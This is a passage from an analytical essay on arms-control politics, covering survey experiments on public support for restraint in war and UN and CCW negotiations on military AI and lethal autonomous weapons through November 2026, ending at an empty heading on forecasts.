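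Governments can attach reservations to a treaty, which exempt them from parts of it. Morrow found that non-democracies with reservations went on to commit slightly more violations than those without, while democracies with reservations did not. So some governments seem to foresee that a rule will constrain them and exempt themselves when they join. This is consistent with the neutrality hypothesis, but also with any other theory in which governments look ahead.

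A proper test of whether neutrality predicts adoption would need a list of proposed limits that includes the failures. For each limit, researchers would use documents written before the decision to determine which states expected to lose and by how much, ideally without knowing how those states voted. They could then check whether the expected losers refused more often than other states that valued the weapon just as highly. Until someone does this, the claim rests on the case histories.

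## Survey experiments on whether the public backs restraint

In Morrow's data, democracies complied better with the laws of war when they had ratified the relevant treaty, and voters may be part of the reason. Survey experiments can test this explanation more directly than data on past wars can.

### How the experiments work

Researchers write a short account of a war and show it to a few thousand people. Everyone reads the same text except for one detail that a computer picks at random, such as whether a treaty forbids an attack, whether the enemy broke the rule first, or how many soldiers the attack would save. Suppose 60% of the people who read nothing about a treaty approve of the attack, but only 50% of those who read that a treaty forbids it. Unless the gap is due to chance, reading about the treaty must have caused it, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average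 in every other way.

Public opinion can restrain a government only if people hear about a violation and disapprove of it, and leaders expect that disapproval and care about it. The experiments mostly test whether people disapprove, because respondents are given a story describing what happened and no leaders take part.

A few researchers have studied the people in power. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia ran an experiment in the British Parliament and found that polling data changed politicians' views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. A drop in approval therefore probably matters to a government, although these studies concerned foreign policy and the use of force in general, not violations of the laws of war.

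### Does the law itself change opinions?

Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, asked whether public opinion puts pressure on a democracy to comply. An early design appears in Chilton's *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*. American respondents read that rebels were attacking the capital of an allied country, and that the US president had ordered airstrikes. The rebels then took shelter in civilians' homes. The story continued in one of eight versions, which combined two details:

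- Some respondents read nothing about the law. Others read that failing to distinguish civilians from fighters violated international norms, or treaties the United States had signed, or norms whose treaties it had not ratified.
- The president either stopped the bombing, and the rebels overthrew the ally, or continued it, which killed civilians but saved the ally.

The bombing is the same whether or not the story mentions a treaty, so any difference in approval must come from the treaty rather than the killing. The design also includes a drawback to restraint, which many surveys leave out.

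The published study found only "qualified support" for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. American experiments on prisoners of war found a clearer link with reciprocity. Respondents' views on how to treat prisoners depended on the enemy's behaviour, most of all among those who believed the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. This group seems to have understood the law as a bargain between the two sides. That understanding fits Morrow's finding that joint ratification strengthens reciprocity, but not the law itself, which has banned reprisals against prisoners since 1929.

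Stephen Roblin's dissertation at Cornell, which Inkstick's *Deep Dive* summarises, also suggests that the law only partly explains public support for restraint. In six experiments, Americans were less willing to support using force when civilian deaths were described as foreseeable rather than accidental, and less willing still when the deaths were intentional. Roblin attributes this to ordinary moral intuitions about harming bystanders rather than to knowledge of the law. If that is right, a government would lose about as much public support over a massacre with or without a treaty. A treaty would matter more for rules that people couldn't work out for themselves, such as a limit on a particular type of bullet.

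### How foreign publics judge an army

Appel and Prorok's statistics suggested that states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners are likely to punish them. That finding would be more plausible if the public in those countries cared how foreign armies fight. In 2019, Lupu and Wallace tested whether people do care, surveying 2,009 Americans, 2,198 Britons and 2,051 French people (*The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, 2024).

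Respondents read about an unnamed government fighting an armed opposition group. The versions differed only in whether recent reports suggested that each side's forces had been "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight. The table shows average approval of each side's conduct, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Respondents | Government violates → follows the law | Opposition violates → follows the law |
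|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Britain | 0.38 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.55 |
| France | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.43 → 0.54 |

Compliance moved average opinion from mild disapproval to mild approval everywhere. It had less effect on what people wanted their own government to do, typically moving answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale from sanctions to aid. Few people wanted to send troops whatever the two sides did. The largest change was in the United States, where 16% supported intervening for an opposition group that followed the law, compared with 8.5% for one that violated it.

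Lupu and Wallace repeated the experiment in March 2024 with 549 Americans to test whether people care less about the law when their own country has something at stake. Compliance raised approval of the foreign government more when the story gave the United States a large interest in the conflict (0.20) than when the interest was small (0.10). The sample is small for so many comparisons, but the results give no sign that the effect disappears when the stakes rise.

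Respondents' reaction to one side's violations didn't depend on what the other side had done. So foreign audiences may punish an army for a violation that its own public would excuse as retaliation. That could help protect a rule when only one side would gain from breaking it, which is where the reciprocity Morrow describes fails.

Two features of the experiments limit what they show about whether treaties work. Every respondent first read a short introduction to the laws of war, which mentioned attacks on civilians and abuse of prisoners, so "violating" the law probably suggested atrocities as well as illegality. No group read a version without information about compliance, so we can't tell whether good conduct wins approval or bad conduct loses it. Lupu and Wallace also point out that real governments lie about how they fight. The public may believe false reports as well as accurate ones.

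### Killing civilians to save soldiers

The most discouraging experiment used a scenario in which respondents' own soldiers were at risk. In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story based on the choice the United States faced in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*), and Congress declares war. The president can order a march on Tehran, in which 20,000 Americans might die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender.

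About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Almost as many approved when it would kill two million, as Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017), although this raised the number of civilians killed for each soldier saved from 5 to 100. An even larger share approved of killing 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Most supporters of the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

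Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion would be unlikely to restrain a president in such a war. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* and disagreed. According to UMass Amherst, their main objection was that the original survey made people choose between bombing a city and losing soldiers. When respondents could answer in their own words, most rejected both and preferred negotiation, withdrawal or strikes on military targets. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. People who had to think about law and ethics before answering were much less likely to approve of the strike.

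The questions can also change what people believe the law is. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found that respondents were more likely to call bombing civilians legal if they had just considered the Iran scenario. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase their support for war crimes.

In a later study, Sagan, Valentino and a colleague asked respondents about a conflict with North Korea. In *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019), Carpenter interprets the results as support for the more hopeful view, because 77% of respondents opposed killing civilians.

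Carpenter and Montgomery have better evidence about what Americans would prefer. But a president who wants to bomb a city would present the choice much as Sagan and Valentino did, with no good alternative and no mention of the Geneva Conventions. So public opinion seems able to protect civilians only when opponents of an attack can cite the law and point to another way to end the war. When following a rule would clearly lead to the deaths of a country's own soldiers, its leaders can't count on the public to insist on following it.

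### Autonomous weapons: principle or performance?

When researchers ask about autonomous weapons without giving any context, most people oppose them. In 2013, Carpenter found this among Americans, including military personnel (Duck of Minerva, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, 2016). In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, 61% opposed using the weapons in war and 22% supported it. Respondents in India supported their use by 50% to 37%, while 60% of those in China opposed it.

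Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected these answers depended on the lack of context. He told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose. Carpenter objected that the scenarios mostly favoured the weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz conceded that no version had described the weapons as worse than others, but replied that the public opposed them before reading anything.

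Later experiments also tested the drawbacks of autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* varied three concerns in a large American sample: accidents, unclear responsibility, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. Opinions depended significantly on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected respondents similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall (Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*).

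*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) finds that many opponents object to these weapons out of moral conviction, while others would change their minds depending on results, especially on whether the weapons protect civilians. If the technology improves and makes fewer errors, opposition should shrink only in the second group.

Another survey suggests that moral objections also apply to a narrow range of uses. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and Taiwan, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. This doesn't necessarily mean that the public has become more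 tolerant since the Ipsos poll, because Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system and Ipsos did not.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. That objection predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon but had almost no relation to support for military AI in general. Even for the autonomous weapon, a general belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor of support. Campaigners can therefore expect more public sympathy for a rule about machines that kill without human control than for broad limits on military AI.

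### What happens when rivals build them

Americans become more willing to support building AI weapons when they hear that others are doing so. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 poll in which support rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing them. In 2025 Gallup found a similar change, from 39% to 53% (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). The share who strongly supported building them roughly doubled, to 25% of the 3,128 adults surveyed (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

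*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment on 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents were told that rivals were already developing them, but it also rose when they were told that allies were. Fear of falling behind can't easily explain why hearing about allies had this effect. Some respondents may have found the weapons more acceptable because other countries were developing them.

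In the same experiment, foreign competition had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. So people can want their country to build a weapon while others have it and still want everyone to give it up. Unlike the states in the prisoner's dilemma, the Americans who changed their answers in the Gallup poll seem to prefer restraint as long as others show it too. If rivals were shown to be keeping a ban, these Americans would no longer have that reason to support building the weapon.

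Most Americans also still support a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after reading arguments against it. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 Americans read the case for and against a ban. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that limits could give enemies "an upper hand", but 74% still favoured a treaty, down from 81% in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. The American government opposed such a ban at the time, so even a large majority gives a government little reason to act if few people vote on the issue.

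The treaty in the Maryland survey included an international agency to enforce it, so respondents could assume that rivals would have to comply. None of these surveys covered a ban that China or Russia refused to join, or one that would disadvantage the United States more than its rivals. Under the neutrality hypothesis, support would drop sharply in both cases. Researchers could test this by randomly varying which countries join the treaty and which lose most from it. They could also vary how well the weapons work, since the experiments on performance measured support for the weapons, not for a ban.

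### From surveys to wars

Peacetime surveys can be a misleading guide to wartime opinion, because the people answering haven't lost relatives or spent months reading about enemy atrocities. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In a 2015 poll that Sagan commissioned, only 46% thought the bombings had been right. The change isn't only due to peace, since most of the 2015 respondents had not lived through the war.

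People can still care about restraint during a war, though. American support for the war in Iraq fell sharply in 2004 after CBS broadcast photographs of soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib. The photographs were hard to deny or explain away. With autonomous weapons, the public might not know whether a person or a machine chose the target, so a government could break a rule requiring human control without voters seeing comparable evidence.

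Evidence from outside the West is also limited. In experiments in Brazil and China, UN approval increased support for using force, so legal arguments can influence opinion in a country without competitive elections. But the Chinese public can't vote its leaders out, and respondents there may be less willing to criticise their army. Lupu and Wallace studied only democracies, partly because public opinion is more likely to affect policy there.

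Because of this difference between political systems, a rule that depends on disapproval at home for enforcement will bind democracies more tightly than their authoritarian rivals, even when the treaty sets the same terms for both. A democratic government that foresees this has a reason to insist on inspections or to stay out of the treaty.

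## Votes and negotiations on AI so far

### Texts that no state opposed

The UN General Assembly passed its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the first, which passed in March with more than 120 co-sponsors. It calls on governments to promote safe and trustworthy AI and to avoid systems that can't operate in line with human rights law. China drafted the second, which passed in July with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. It calls for helping developing countries build up their own AI.

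Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, and neither sets limits precise enough to show that a government has broken them. The Chinese text also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China could use against American controls on chip exports. The United States co-sponsored the text anyway and kept the controls. This illustrates the less hopeful version of the neutrality hypothesis, in which states agree because they give up nothing.

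In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. The panel summarises research on civilian AI and has no power to prescribe policy. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel would hardly weaken the United States against China, which voted in favour, so the United States seems to have objected to the UN having any role in governing AI. The neutrality hypothesis can't explain this kind of refusal.

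### Human control of nuclear weapons

No government openly supports letting a machine decide on a nuclear strike. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both presidents gave up little by making that statement, because human control leaves the decision with the leaders themselves, and a system that launched by mistake would endanger its owner as well as the enemy. They attached no inspections or timetable to it, Biden left office two months later, and the two governments have not since turned it into a treaty.

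A General Assembly resolution on the same subject did worse. Mexico and other states proposed it in 2025, as TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports. It expresses concern that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The First Committee, where the Assembly's members deal with disarmament, approved it by a large majority, but dozens of states abstained and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

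So the United States opposed a text whose central demand it had already accepted elsewhere. One possible reason is that the resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. The United Nations gives its subject as AI in "command, control and communication systems", and nuclear powers may well want AI to sort data from early-warning sensors. They may also dislike letting states without nuclear weapons set terms for those that have them. A government that votes against a particular text in a particular forum may still accept the rule itself.

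### The military AI summits

Governments have also met outside the UN at summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The declarations aren't binding, but fewer states have been willing to sign them:

| Summit | Endorsed the declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states | Yes | No |
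| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The A Coruña text lists principles such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to limit themselves more than their rivals did.

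The drop from 60 to 35 fits that description, but it's hard to see how voluntary principles about training and testing would have put anyone at a disadvantage. Ukraine relies on drones to survive and still signed. American policy had also changed under a new president, who was generally hostile to international statements on AI, and some allies may have preferred not to sign without the United States. The summits are therefore better evidence about politics in 2026 than about which limits armies could accept.

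The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also took military AI to the General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, to ask the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the subject.

### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons have a much longer record. The General Assembly passed a resolution on them each year from 2023 to 2025, and the First Committee approved a fourth in October 2026. The figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* for 2023, the United Nations for 2024, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* for 2025, and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* for 2026.

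| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Collect states' views in a report |
| 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiating later |
| 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move on to negotiating an instrument |

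The demand became stronger each year, but support hardly changed. If governments had been weighing how each text could hurt their interests, some should have withdrawn their support as the texts moved closer to a negotiation. Few did, which suggests that either nearly all of them want negotiations or they think voting in favor has no consequences for them.

The Assembly's other practices support the second reading, at least for some states. In 2025 it endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East by 173 votes to 3, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). It has endorsed the zone since 1974, but the zone still doesn't exist. The 2026 text on autonomous weapons also called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so a state that wanted only guidelines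 could vote for it.

The list of opponents changed more than the totals. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Türkiye were among those that abstained. In 2026 the five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had voted for the 2023 text.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

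The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons in a group of government experts since 2017. In 2023 they gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, then spent 30 days over three years revising a single draft, and adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

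The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week to prepare for the CCW's review conference, gives the main governments' positions in their own words. In den Bosch told the delegates that the agreed elements include:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies to these weapons
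- a requirement of human judgement and control, to make sure that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risks over a weapon's whole life, based on the requirement that people can understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The GGE on LAWS took years to agree on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, although the version in its *Rolling text* (2025) is close to the usual one, which is a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The American delegate called agreement on a description one of the group's two main advances, along with the paragraphs on human control.

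The report left out a good deal. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Panama missed practical guidance on how to exercise human control, and any mention of ethics. France listed four gaps:

- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified
- limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission
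- the technical features of testing
- how to apply accountability in practice.

The United States also named the review of modified systems as unfinished, but said the group had simply run out of time.

The missing parts would have told armies what to do. The parts that survived mostly restate existing law or let each government decide how to apply it. Russia told the same meeting that human control was important and that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. In the 1970s, the superpowers likewise accepted the principle behind the rules on attack but weakened the verb that stated the obligation.

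### What the main governments wanted

**The United States** proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. In its working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it argued that existing humanitarian law already applies, and that states can adopt voluntary rules faster and update them as technology changes. It objected that a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, creating separate legal regimes. It also argued that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that they may harm fewer civilians than weapons without autonomy.

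The argument about speed is reasonable, and the one about civilians could turn out to be right for some weapons. The argument about separate regimes is weaker, because voluntary rules avoid dividing states into those that are bound and those that aren't only by binding none of them. But the worry behind it is real, since a treaty that American forces obeyed and Russia or China had never joined would not affect both sides equally.

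**Russia** told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had large advantages that could help armies comply with humanitarian law. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. According to Jurist, Russia relied in November on an earlier paper in which it had asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

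**China** has been harder to place. It welcomed the experts' report and said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW, through consensus-based negotiations on a mandate acceptable to all. In 2022 it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with a list of features that included being impossible to stop once launched and learning to exceed what humans expect. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. China could therefore support a ban that used its own definition without giving anything up, but a ban that covered the weapons now in development would require it to make concessions.

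**India**, which has moved away from outright opposition, asked for enough time to keep deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states live in "different security realities".

The Europeans agreed on the direction but differed on how hard to push for a treaty. Austria said another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but acknowledged that others disagreed and said it would work for a text everyone could accept. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and did not commit itself to a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Britain also did not join a call by 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy,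 for a strict negotiating mandate.

**Peru** mattered because its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, chaired the committee that dealt with the mandate. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Schialer's draft kept the protocol but spread 30 days of talks over two years. He was seeking a compromise as chair, so the draft isn't good evidence of Peru's own preferences.

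### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traces the dispute to the rights of observers, who include campaigners and the Red Cross. When the delegates reached the mandate, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to the wording after that. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the stages are specific:

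1. By Thursday evening the draft had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon the chairs tried a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate". Delegates weren't sure what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night this became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
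4. At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
5. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced the first, and the second had gone.

A draft Reuters saw on the Friday had already put off binding rules, which supports this account (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)). The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, and any state can block that too.

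Reactions to the outcome reflected the speakers' roles. The Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a glass half full or half empty.

The experts' mandate has changed in small steps since 2021. That year the members told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous at the time. In 2023 the members asked for the elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for an instrument. The latest change may not be a shift for the United States, which had already described the group's ultimate goal as producing an instrument in a 2024 submission. It counted non-binding instruments among the possible results.

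The talks also revealed less about American limits than campaigners suggest. When any state can block a text, only the most reluctant one has to reveal its limits. Russia objected to "negotiate" in the last hours, so the United States never had to decide whether to block the word on its own. Løvold also reports hallway talk that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, the concessions made during the night could not have won Russia over, and the majority gave up its text and got very little in return.

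### Support at each level of commitment

Campaigners and journalists cite very different numbers of states in favour of rules on autonomous weapons, mostly because the figures measure support for different things.

| What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| An Assembly text calling for negotiations on an instrument, October 2026 | 163 |
| A binding instrument, in any statement so far | 130 |
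| A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one, at the November conference | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the experts' draft | Over 70 |
| A joint call for a strict negotiating mandate, October 2026 | 50 |
| A one-year deadline, at the November conference | About 12 |

The 130 is a campaign count from Stop Killer Robots (2026), and so is the 98. Different sources can describe the same count differently. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, mentions only support in its headline, while Jurist describes the 98 as including states that were merely open to negotiating.

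The rows aren't strictly comparable. The UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128, so 98 is 77% of the states that could have spoken in Geneva, not far below the 84% of UN members that voted yes in New York. A state may also leave a joint statement unsigned for trivial reasons, but the fall from 163 to 50 is too large for such reasons to explain all of it. The number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later. Being ready to negotiate on a draft is a more specific commitment than a vote in the Assembly, so this growth is better evidence of a real shift.

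Even the 50 may be promising less than it appears. They asked for negotiations inside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have to agree to the result. A government with a hostile neighbour could safely support that, because it would get either a treaty that also bound the neighbour or no treaty. Its support therefore doesn't show that it would join a treaty that left the neighbour out.

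### Do states with advanced programmes resist more?

Alignment with Russia explains more of the no votes across the two years than advanced autonomous weapons do. If fear of losing an advantage drives the resistance, the leaders in these weapons should oppose a treaty most. The United States, Russia and Israel fit this well, but the other states that voted no don't. Belarus and North Korea are not leaders in the technology, and neither were Mali and Niger in 2023, though all four were close to Russia when they voted.

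Some capable states are also on the other side. France and Germany, which have large arms industries, joined the call for a strict mandate. India voted no in 2023 and was not among the opponents in 2026, although nothing suggests it had lost interest in the weapons. The United States went from yes to no in the same period, when its government changed far more than its technical position. An advanced programme seems to make opposition more likely, but a change of president can matter as much.

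Several rival powers want autonomous weapons and haven't agreed to give them up together. As with nuclear weapons, this fits the explanation based on military value better than the one based on neutrality. But it isn't decisive, because the powers have no reason to believe the sacrifice would be equal. A drone that needs permission to fire can differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software, so a state that obeyed a ban could not be confident that its rivals were obeying it too. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put drones and AI in their dead zone.

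Some of the objections have nothing to do with military advantage. A state could hold that existing law is sufficient whatever weapons it had, and India's objection to parallel negotiations is about the forum. Not all such arguments can be taken at face value, since a government that wants a weapon will naturally prefer to talk about procedure. But the American votes on the scientific panel and on nuclear command show that governments sometimes refuse texts that would not reduce their military advantage.

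### Have reported failures changed anyone's mind?

Shock has helped some campaigns against weapons, so reports that AI contributed to civilian deaths might lead governments to act. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about Lavender, a system that had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers knew it was wrong in some cases. Armies have since used AI-assisted weapons elsewhere in the Middle East and in Ukraine and Sudan.

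There is little sign that this changed the positions that matter. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2026, and the United States also shifted toward opposition. At the September meeting, Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama argued for negotiations by citing the pace of technology and the years already spent talking. None mentioned a particular attack. The number of states ready to negotiate rose over the period, but the draft they were endorsing also became more complete, which is the simpler explanation for the rise.

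One reason may be that the reported failures mostly involve systems outside the scope of the CCW talks, which cover only weapons that attack without further approval. Edwards also distinguishes these weapons from tools that help an operator find targets. Lavender, for example, recommended targets, and people then approved the strikes, often after a very brief check. A government can therefore deplore what happened in Gaza and still say, correctly, that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

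### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. The main argument for leaving is the veto, which Russia has used on procedure as well as substance. At the CCW's 2024 annual meeting, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other members restricted observers, so they met informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Russia held up the agenda again in 2026. Under the new mandate it keeps its veto until at least 2028, when the weapons may be too common to limit. A process with voting, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, could produce a clear prohibition even if Russia stayed away.

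Supporters of keeping the talks in the CCW cite its membership. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* points out that the CCW's members include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. The Russian Foreign Ministry calls the CCW the only optimal forum for the same reason, and accuses the states behind the New York consultations of trying to open a parallel track. Russia's argument is hard to separate from a wish to keep the veto, but Japan, South Korea and South Africa also want the talks to stay. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate as much as Austria did, but cautioned against moving the talks because splitting them could deepen the divisions.

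As with landmines, a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably be stricter and would leave out the states building the most capable weapons. That trade-off looks worse for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Poland and Finland, which have just left the mine ban, would be giving up a weapon that Russia was using next door, and Ukraine could hardly join. The treaty might still create some stigma, and campaigners could reasonably prefer that to another decade of talks in Geneva. But they shouldn't count on support from the 163 states that voted for the October resolution, because it called on the CCW to start negotiations and didn't endorse moving them elsewhere.

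Panama raised an option in between, based on Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members, if there are at least eighteen of them, call a conference to consider a new protocol. All states may attend, including those outside the CCW. Russia and the United States couldn't stop the conference from meeting, but they could argue that it must decide by consensus, and the treaty is unclear on that point. Panama also suggested that if the experts received only another mandate to talk, they should meet for no more than five days a year.

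## Which AI measures could win nearly all states

Governments have accepted AI texts that require little of them and stalled over texts that might make them give something up. The record of earlier limits suggests seven questions that help predict how a new proposal will fare.

### Seven questions for any proposal

1. Who gains or loses militarily? The comparison that counts is between a state and its own rivals, so Finland's answer on landmines depends on Russia.
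2. Who pays economically? Hardly any civilian needed a blinding laser, but ordinary businesses use the same AI models that armies do.
3. What could a cheat gain before the others catch it? This depends on how quickly a secret violation pays off as well as on how much it is worth.
4. Is the line clear enough for both sides to recognise a violation?
5. Does checking the rule expose secrets that a rival could exploit?
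6. How many states must join before the measure works?
7. How much would states have to change their behaviour?

The answers affect one another, since inspection matters only if a state could gain by cheating. A proposal that does well on the first six questions often does so by requiring very little of states, which counts against it on the last.

| Measure | Who loses militarily | Who pays | Gain from secret cheating | Clear line | Checking exposes secrets | States needed | Change in behaviour |
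|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear use | Hardly anyone | Nobody | Little | Yes, for the launch itself | Yes, very important ones | Nine | Almost none |
| Notice of serious AI incidents, crisis hotlines | Nobody much | Developers, a little | Some, by hiding failures | No | Some | A few at first | Small |
| Protecting hospitals and relief work from AI-enabled attack | Armies that attack them | Nobody much | Little | Mostly | A few | All | Small on paper |
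| No AI in making biological weapons | States with secret programmes | Developers, a little | Possibly large | Yes for weapons, no for research | Yes, trade secrets | All | Small for most |
| Shared methods of safety testing | Nobody much | Developers, a little | Little | No | Depends on the test | A few | Small |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Leaders in drones, states short of soldiers | Arms makers | Large | Partly | Yes | All major military powers | Large |
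| Limits on training the most capable models | Depends on the design | Leading developers and their customers | Very large | For computing power, not for ability | Yes | Two at first | Very large |

### Forecasts for the seven measures

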